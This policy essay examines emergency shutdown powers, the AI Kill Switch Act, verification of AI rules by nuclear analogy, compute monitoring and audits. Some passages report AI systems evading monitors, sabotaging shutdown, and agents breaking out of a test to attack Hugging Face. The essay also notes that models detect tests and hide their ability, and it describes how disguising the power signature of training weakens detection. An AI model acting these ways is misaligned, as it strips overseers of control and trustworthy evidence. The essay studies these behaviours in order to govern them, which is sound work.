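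Mark and Scher argue that a law requiring approval before release could survive a challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and put the burden of proof on the government. They expect much more trouble for a law that made AI research secret. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test it failed in 1971 when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government gave up the case after a newspaper printed similar material. The government could point to a weapon known to be devastating in that case, whereas many of the feared harms from AI have not happened.

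The distinction between reviewing a release and classifying research is sound in principle, because a reviewer can test what a model does, while classification stops people from explaining ideas to each other. It is less clear in practice because most safety tests judge a language model by the text it writes. A court might therefore treat a required test as regulation of content, which the government can defend only with a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think preventing help with biological weapons would qualify as a compelling reason. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants far stricter limits on AI development, but their argument here counts against broad restrictions, since a worldwide ban prompted by a few bugs would be hard to describe as narrow.

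### What a sound mandate contains

A statute for emergency orders needs at least six provisions, and each of them answers a fault in the June letter.

The mandate should define its trigger by the harm officials expect and by how much the model adds to what people can already do. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale covers how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. Lawmakers could borrow these measures, but a public body should set the cut-offs because the companies drafting the scale have products to sell.

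The standard of proof should rise with the length of the order. An official who has had a report for two hours cannot prove much, but after two weeks she should have strong evidence or let the order end. On the first day, she should give the company written reasons specific enough for its engineers to test. She should show any classified evidence to a judge in private.

A time limit has to cover every stage, or officials can get round it. Under the encryption rules, they could do so by referring a case to the president. The order should lapse unless a judge extends it after a prompt hearing at which the government carries the burden of proof. Officials should have to use the mildest measure that would work and explain why anything milder would fail.

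The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the bill closest to a law devoted to such orders. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

| Provision | Letter of 12 June | AI Kill Switch Act |
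|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | None stated | A "covered incident" of four listed kinds, which must already have happened |
| Standard of proof | None stated | None; the Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred |
| Written reasons | None | A report to Congress, with no deadline; none required for the company |
| Time limit | "Until further notice" | None |
| Quick review by a judge | Exempt from ordinary court review | Appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, with no deadline for a ruling |
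| Narrower remedy | Not considered in the letter | Action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident |

Under this bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, acting through the Director of CISA and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. CISA works with the operators of power grids and hospitals, so it should know better than Commerce what a shutdown would break. But all four officials answer to the president, and nobody outside the executive branch has to agree. In October, Frazier (2026) complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who decides, what gets shut off and when. The bill is fairly clear about who decides but much less clear about when.

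The Secretary's power applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. Four kinds of incident can trigger it: sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal nobody intended. The last two require no minimum harm. A model that hid a trivial action from a monitor could therefore trigger the same power as one that blacked out a city, and the only limit on the Secretary would be the word "proportionate".

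The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the exclusion covered the whole episode. The government would reply that the test ended once the agents were attacking someone else's computers. Congress should settle this in the bill's text, since Lieu has been using such break-ins to argue for passing it.

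The remedies are the best part. The Secretary could suspend one account or one pattern of use instead of a whole model. The company would have to warn users and preserve the weights so that the system could be restored later. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million for each day it did so.

The right of appeal is weaker than it looks. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as refused. It would be better if the order lapsed instead, because an official who can refuse a petition by ignoring it has little reason to read it. The company can then go to court, but the bill gives its customers no right of appeal, so a business like Legion would have to rely on its supplier to object.

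Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill also would not make its own procedure the only route for emergency orders, so export controls would remain available. A Commerce Secretary who found the bill's conditions inconvenient could send another letter instead. Neither bill had become law by early December. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to act before the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

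### June again, under a statute

Suppose the AI Kill Switch Act had been in force on 12 June and the Secretary of Homeland Security had used it against Fable 5. Since nobody had died or lost $100 million, the Secretary would probably have claimed loss of control. The bill's examples of this include a system that disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context", and a jailbroken model does roughly that. Anthropic would have replied that Amazon's researchers were red-teaming. It might also have argued that the revenue test covers the previous calendar year, when Fable 5 was not yet on sale, though a court could well count the company's other models.

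Anthropic would probably have won this argument, but not quickly. It could have petitioned as late as Sunday evening, and the Secretary could have waited until Friday 19 June to answer. The actual export controls ended 11 days later. Unless the appeals court had moved unusually fast, the company could have won its case and still been offline for as long as it actually was.

Suppose the statute had all six provisions. On Friday evening an official reads the Amazon report and has reasonable grounds to worry, which is enough for a five-day order. She tells Anthropic in writing which technique concerns her and orders it to block that technique as far as it can and suspend accounts that use it. Mythos 5 stays available because the report is not about it, and the invented network of eleven hospitals, if admitted by then, keeps scanning its patient records system.

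Over the weekend, CAISI tries the same requests on weaker models. If Anthropic's account is right, those models find the same flaws, and the judge lets the order lapse on Wednesday. If Sacks's account is right, the tests show Fable 5 producing an attack that other tools can't. The judge then extends the order for two weeks and can widen it to a full suspension while Anthropic trains a better classifier. Anthropic actually had one ready within 18 days.

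Under the narrow order, attackers would have had a dangerous tool for up to five days if Sacks was right and Anthropic's first attempt at a block failed. The statute could reduce that risk by allowing a complete shutdown for 48 hours when an official explains in writing why blocking the technique would not be enough. With that limit, a mistaken shutdown might have cut off Fable 5's users for two days instead of 18.

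## Verifying that the rules are kept

In June 2026 anyone could try to use Fable 5 to check whether Anthropic had obeyed the order on it. Few other rules on access are so easy to check. If a company ignored the August framework's reported limits on employees' use of a model under review, outsiders would not notice. An authority that cannot detect such violations has only nominal control. The rules hold back honest companies while dishonest ones get ahead, which gives the honest ones a reason to stop complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about states, which may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't tell whether rivals are doing the same.

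The authority's own conduct needs checking too. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that security agencies might test models in secret, with few ways for companies or the public to challenge the results. Believing an official who says a model failed a classified test takes as much trust as believing a company that says its model passed. Inspectors also learn a great deal about the companies they inspect. Baker and colleagues point out that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

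### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency has checked since the 1960s that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A state with a comprehensive agreement declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Plant operators measure what enters and leaves, and inspectors compare those measurements with their own. Between visits, cameras record the storage areas, and seals on containers show whether anyone has opened them.

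The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 110 kg left, but inspectors find 107 kg. If their measurements are usually accurate to within about 1 kg, someone has to explain the missing 3 kg. At a plant handling twenty times as much, the same percentage error comes to 20 kg, so a thief could take two significant quantities without leaving a suspicious gap. Large plants therefore need seals and cameras as well as good accounts.

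Inspectors also have to discover that nuclear material is missing before a state can use it in a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. It would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should detect a loss within roughly these conversion times. The traditional goals are about a month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A state that took plutonium metal could therefore make bomb components before inspectors met their one-month goal.

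Iraq exposed a bigger gap. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq's declarations had been largely correct about the material they covered but very incomplete.

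In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take dust samples, in which a few particles can reveal secret enrichment. But states can decline the protocol, and some of the lightest inspections are in the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Safeguards there cover only selected facilities under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

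### Chemical and biological weapons

In routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared sites, including more than 200 industrial plants in a typical year. They also watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and confirmed in July 2023 that no declared stocks remained.

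Any member state can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not. The host cannot refuse, though it can cover equipment unrelated to the complaint. No state appears to have ever requested one. A government that requested one would be publicly accusing another, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and might face a demand in return.

Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. The right to inspect any site deters little if using it causes a diplomatic dispute. An AI authority would do better to choose some sites by lottery each year for surprise inspections, so that a visit wouldn't imply an accusation.

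The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and many Western officials doubted that they would work, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of a pathogen from one vial, using the same fermenters that make vaccines. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

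The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty but soon began breaking it on a huge scale, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The outside world learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Soviets cleaned up the laboratories before British and American experts visited in 1991, and the experts left suspicious but without proof. President Yeltsin admitted the programme the following year.

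Anyone with one copy of a model's weights can make more, which makes weights more like anthrax than plutonium. The case of the Soviet biological weapons program suggests that inspectors who arrive late and by appointment will learn less than one employee can tell them.

### Computing power

Chips are the part of AI most like plutonium, because they are scarce, very few factories can make the best ones, and inspectors can count them. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that computing power has far more innocent uses than nuclear material does, so inspectors also need to know what the chips are being used for.

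Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks, much as the IAEA did after Iraq. Inspectors have to check that declared uses of computing power are what the operator says, and that there are no undeclared ones. They could use security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that operators could probably get round the chip features, traffic recorders and sensors until researchers had made much more progress, but that whistleblower programmes were ready to use.

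*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of accounting for chips. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done. A verifier re-runs some of the declared jobs on trusted computers to check whether the results match, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a forbidden training run.

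Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirms jobs that used 65 million chip-hours, the remaining 7 million are far too few for such a run, but over ten months they would add up to one. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent protracted diversion. Ten such data centres could also pool their unconfirmed chip-hours, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make that easier.

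Researchers who reviewed verification methods found that most needed years of research, but argued that physical access could often replace them. If the operator lets them in, inspectors can count chips and install cameras without new technology.

Researchers have since made progress in detecting training from electricity use. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study had established how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham supplied figures that October in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their program follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm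 rate of 1%.

An operator can obscure the rhythm in power use by varying the amount of work in each step. The strongest version of this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise made training take between two and nearly four times as much computing power. But all the power readings were simulated, and the program would also flag other machinery with a similar rhythm.

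Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related method on one real chip. He recorded the electric current the chip drew during permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. But it needs a reference recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson mixed about 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recording that set the alarm threshold, the program stopped detecting one kind of disguised training. It gave no sign of a fault, and a check with undisguised training would not have revealed one, because the program still caught that. An inspector would therefore have to control what the chip does during the recording.

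*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes monitoring the data centre's external connection instead. A verifier would store a hash of everything that went in or out, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. This would provide evidence of what the chips had done, but someone would still have to decide whether the rules allowed it.

None of these methods shows who is using a finished model. An authority over access would need them mainly to find out that a new model exists, since its developer might not disclose it.

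### Test results and stolen weights

When a developer reports that its model stayed below a capability threshold, an outside evaluator can check the claim by repeating the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how well this worked at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had only ordinary customer access and worked under confidential contracts. They tested a model once, and the company could then update it without telling them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins wrote in July 2026 that neither the government nor outside evaluators were ready for large-scale testing of models before release.

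An evaluator also has to know that the model being tested is the one customers will get. Substituting a different model would be like replacing stolen nuclear fuel with a dummy fuel assembly, which the IAEA lists among the ways to hide a theft. Scher and Thiergart suggested running the model in a protected part of the chip that can prove which code and weights it is using without revealing them, but they doubted that existing chips were secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state.

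Even an honest test of the right model can mislead, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that does may behave more cautiously than it would with real users, or hide some of its ability. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with logs of real use, but before release the only real use is inside the company.

Although auditors can't prove that a model's weights have never leaked, they can find out whether stealing them would be difficult. Security firms do this with penetration tests, in which they try to break in. The method is well established in other industries, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for AI companies because good testers find weaknesses that a checklist misses. Its main weakness is that a failed attempt shows only that those testers couldn't break in with the time they had, while a real attacker may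 be an intelligence agency or a bribed employee.

The IAEA's reasoning about detection times suggests putting most of the effort into preventing the theft of model weights. Someone who steals plutonium needs at least a week before they can use it in a weapon, while someone who steals weights could be running the model the same day. Limiting the data centre's outgoing connection slows the theft and gives staff a chance to notice it. At 10 megabytes a second, copying one terabyte of weights takes more than a day. Text answers to users are much smaller and could still get through.

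### Users and internal use

Checking who has access requires no new research, because developers already log which account sends each request. An inspector can compare last month's active accounts with the list of approved organisations and ask about any account that doesn't belong to one. The authority could also submit a few fake applications that should be rejected, much as inspectors send teenagers into shops to try to buy alcohol.

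A log shows which account was used but not who used it. The group that reached Mythos Preview in April included one of Anthropic's own contractors, whose credentials might have looked normal to an inspector. A developer could also edit its logs before an inspection. Requiring it to send the authority a hash of each day's log that evening would make this much harder, because any later change to the log would change the hash.

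Use inside the company is the hardest to check. Nobody outside sees it, and staff who do could lose their jobs for reporting a problem. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover it, with access to internal records and interviews with staff, but at the end of 2025 outside assessments still concentrated on models and rarely looked at how companies operated. Illinois will require something simpler under SB 315, its new law on frontier AI. Large developers must send a state agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so the agency will learn mostly what the developer has already noticed and is willing to put in writing.

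The incident reports required by the law may not fill the gap. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar break-in would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

Whistleblowers are the best available check on internal use. SB 315 forbids developers from punishing employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, if those employees assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and to send monthly updates to the person who raised one. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well whistleblower programmes work, since this depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are. The check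 will weaken if AI agents take over work that people now do, because fewer people will see anything worth reporting.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws on frontier developers that requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the California and New York laws only require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies.

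Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks each year whether a developer has substantially complied with its duties, chiefly to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. It can see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Failing to have an audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

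The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. But a developer that dislikes a strict report can hire a more lenient auditor the next year, so an auditor who hopes to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI can hardly avoid relying on a few clients, because so few companies are big enough to need them.

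Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for auditors, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois requires auditors to have relevant expertise but does not license them. The X Radio reported that late amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit, partly to answer concerns from Anthropic, so a company facing an audit helped shape the rules for it.

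California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. One sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit a company's compliance with state law on AI, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

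Illinois could deal with the conflict of interest fairly cheaply. It will already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, so it could collect the auditors' pay the same way and assign the auditors itself.

Two other weaknesses would remain. A developer could pass easily by promising little in its own framework, as under California's law. The state is also entitled only to the redacted report. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as secrecy allows, but the law gives officials no clear right to read the original if they suspect the developer removed too much.

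Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. The first matches the best current practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, provided what they consider one of the earliest examples when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider the third and fourth levels infeasible for now. The first Illinois audits will therefore be much better at catching carelessness than deliberate deception.

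### Checking the authority

Verifying that the authority keeps its rules should start with a log of its admission decisions. Each entry should give the applicant, the criteria applied, the reasons, the date, the official responsible and anyone who objected from outside the normal process. Without such entries, nobody could later work out whether Anthropic or the US government had kept a hospital out of Anthropic's top access tier. Officials can keep sensitive entries secret and still deposit a daily hash of the log with a court or auditor, so that they cannot rewrite a decision undetected after someone complains.

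The authority should then publish its totals, which outsiders can check much as inspectors check plutonium stocks. Suppose it began the quarter with 1,240 approved organisations, admitted 180 and removed 35. It should end with 1,385, but the developer's systems show 1,391 with active accounts. Plutonium measurements have some error, but accounts can be counted exactly, so each of the six extra accounts needs an explanation. The cause may be a clerical mistake, an intruder or an unrecorded favour. The comparison works only if the developer and the authority keep separate records, because an omission from a shared database would affect both totals.

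Someone independent has to read the files, including the classified ones, to judge whether the decisions were fair, because totals cannot show this. In the US government this is the job of an inspector general, who audits and investigates an agency from within. A random sample of 60 files would include at least one improper decision about 95% of the time if one decision in 20 were improper. But if only six decisions in 1,385 were improper, a sample of that size would include none of them about three times in four. An inspector general should also read every file in which a senior official overruled the reviewers, or in which the applicant had business or political ties to the people deciding.

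Inspectors general have some protection from the agencies they investigate. If one reports a particularly serious problem, the head of the agency must pass the report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general have less protection from the president, who can dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving either. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but did not give them their jobs back.

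## Oversight by elected representatives

A president can dismiss inspectors general but not members of Congress, and only Congress can change the law under which an access authority works. Elected representatives have five main tools for overseeing such an authority, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What it lets representatives do | How it stood for US access decisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
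| Being informed | Learn what the authority decides, ideally before it acts | Members wrote letters asking for information |
| Holding hearings | Question officials in person | The head of export controls answered some questions in July |
| Controlling money | Cut a budget, raise it or attach conditions | The export-control agency asked for far more enforcement money |
| Requiring renewal | End a power or an order unless they vote to continue it | The June order on Anthropic had no end date |
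| Vetoing a decision | Cancel one decision and leave the power in place | Possible only through a new law, which the president can veto |

A legislative committee's stronger oversight tools, such as hearings and budget cuts, depend on its weakest, which is getting information about an authority's decisions. If the committee doesn't know that an authority has refused a hospital access to an AI system, it can't ask about the refusal at a hearing, let alone cut the authority's budget over it.

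### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once had all five tools for overseeing a dangerous technology. The 1946 act that set up the civilian Atomic Energy Commission also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each house could belong to the same party. *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Davis, 2004) describes how the committee worked. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and the committee insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. The committee had about 20 staff, at a time when the law limited most committees to ten.

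Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the United States had or where they were. He found out only in 1971, when he joined the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had a right to that information.

Senators on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held the confirmation hearings for new members of the Atomic Energy Commission, and they approved John McCone as chairman only after he promised to run the agency broadly as they wanted. By 1963 the commission needed a new law every year to authorise all its activities, and the committee wrote it. From 1951 the commission also had to submit any plan to share atomic secrets with another country to the committee and wait 30 days, so that Congress could block it. The committee seldom needed to use such vetoes, because the commission usually settled disagreements with it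 beforehand.

Despite these formal powers, the committee was fairly passive until late 1949. In the 1950s it fought the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who withheld information he considered part of his confidential advice to the president. But observers credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals, and with most of the civilian power programme.

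All of those achievements promoted nuclear technology. The committee's members believed in it, and in the early years they generally defended the commission against critics elsewhere in Congress. Symington was shocked by the influence that Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine programme, had inside the committee. Other members of Congress knew too little to object, since the committee controlled the secret information and normally gave both houses a single agreed bill. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it the following year.

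The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was powerful because it had a right to be informed, but it judged reactor safety poorly because it was close to the industry and no other committee had the same information. Congress could give an AI committee the same right while letting other committees see the files and limiting how long members serve. Keeping members from growing close to the industry would be harder. In 2025, technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to a campaign fund that backs candidates friendly to the industry. Atomic contractors never had that much money to spend on elections.

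### Secrets that members can't discuss

People have often cited the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing intelligence agencies (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Congress instead created separate intelligence committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. The law requires agencies to keep these committees "fully and currently informed", as it did for the atomic committee, but the president can limit briefings on the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress.

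Legislators who are briefed on a secret programme may be able to do very little about it. In 2003 officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on the NSA's warrantless surveillance of Americans. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He then locked a copy of the letter in a safe. In 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no, which Wyden knew was false but could not say. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

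Members of Congress who oversee AI access would also be unable to discuss some of what they learn, because the NSA's benchmark is classified and files on applicants may describe unrepaired flaws. Suppose a senator learned in a secret briefing that an official had kept a network of eleven hospitals off a partner list for no good reason. She could complain to the official, but she could not tell the hospitals which objection they needed to answer. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the authority to publish its criteria, number of refusals and waiting times, which members could then discuss freely. Each member who receives a secret briefing should also have at least one cleared technical adviser present.

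### Letters and a hearing

Six days after the order that led to the shutdown of Fable 5, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick the letter already mentioned, which Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published. Its 12 questions went well beyond legal procedure. The members asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for lifting the order, and they asked whether other developers had received or would receive similar orders. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to hear classified material in private.

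Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, the day the White House announced that its framework was finished. Their letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), contained nine requests with a 30-day deadline. The senators asked who makes access decisions, on what legal basis, and how a company can rebut the evidence against it. They also asked what authority officials rely on when they informally tell a developer to change a model, and how they record such demands. They argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, and that a sound review process needs a statute.

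Neither letter appears to have received a public reply. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the September appeal from left and right to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the appeal, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that on 6 October, a month after the senators' deadline, two Democratic senators were asking how much industry had influenced the still-secret document.

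A single hearing produced more information than all this correspondence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July to discuss his budget. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that the June order had gone through no interagency review and said none was required. Asked whether BIS had analysed the models itself, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order.

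Kessler's most revealing answer was to Ami Bera, a California Democrat who doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that developers now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models, which the agency could use if they ignored the executive order's supposedly voluntary procedure. This answer, which no letter had elicited, is good evidence for the critics who call the procedure licensing in all but name.

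BIS was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Members could have gone further and made part of the increase conditional on BIS publishing criteria for orders like the one in June. Such a condition would be much harder for the agency to ignore than a letter from four members.

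Senator Mark Warner, who signed the August letter, has proposed a stronger right to information, but for the NSA rather than Congress. His Secure AI Act would require developers to give the agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the bill would not require the government's approval or make a developer fix anything.

### What the midterms change

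Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In 2026 they could write letters and ask questions at hearings that Republicans scheduled. As the majority, they will choose hearing topics, call witnesses and issue subpoenas, which legally require people to testify or hand over documents. A determined administration can still delay compliance. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, President Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

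The new majority has not settled who should do this work. In a letter released in September, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona called for a bipartisan select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea on 19 November in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He wanted a committee with its own power and resources that would complement the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

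Van Hollen responded within days by promising a bipartisan joint committee of both houses, stronger oversight by existing committees, and votes on bipartisan AI bills, including bills to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). But on 1 December Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as leader in a secret ballot, rejecting Van Hollen, the joint committee's most prominent backer in the race (MPR News, 2026, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*).

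The Senate can create a select committee by resolution, without the House or the president, so senators could have an AI committee within weeks. However, Davis reports an argument that the Atomic Energy Commission might have ignored its duty to keep Congress informed if that duty had been set out only in a resolution and not in a statute. Giving the AI committee a legal right to be told about access decisions would take a law, which President Trump would have to sign unless two-thirds of each house overrode his veto.

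Hickenlooper also wrote that the committee would help position Democrats as "the party Americans trust". He was open about this political motive, but it is a bad basis for a committee that will need Republican votes and secret information from a Republican administration. The atomic committee allowed at most five members from one party in each group of nine, and the same limit would be a useful safeguard.

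### Overriding a restriction

The Center for American Progress wants its proposed safeguards, including a possible congressional override, to apply whichever legal power a president uses to restrict a model. This would prevent a president from avoiding the safeguards by using export controls.

The simplest override would let a majority of either house cancel a restriction, much as Congress could once block the atomic commission's plans. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress can now cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president, who will usually want to defend the decision. When Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency Trump declared at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Hickenlooper expected Democrats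 to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least 11 Republicans to override a veto.

Congress can avoid having to override a presidential veto by making a restriction end after a fixed time unless both houses vote to continue it. For example, if a president wanted to keep an order against a model, the order's opponents would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto and end it. Under a renewal rule, the order would lapse after, say, 60 days unless a majority of each house voted to continue it. The law would have to guarantee a quick vote on renewal, because otherwise 41 senators could end a justified restriction by refusing to close debate.

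If a restriction lapses unless Congress renews it, a dangerous model could return to the market because Congress was in recess or deadlocked over something else. Congressional renewal therefore suits long restrictions better than emergencies. A judge could decide whether an order should last for days or weeks, and Congress could vote only if officials wanted to keep it for several months. By then, the decision depends more on how much risk the public should accept than on whether one jailbreak works, and elected representatives are well placed to make that judgment.

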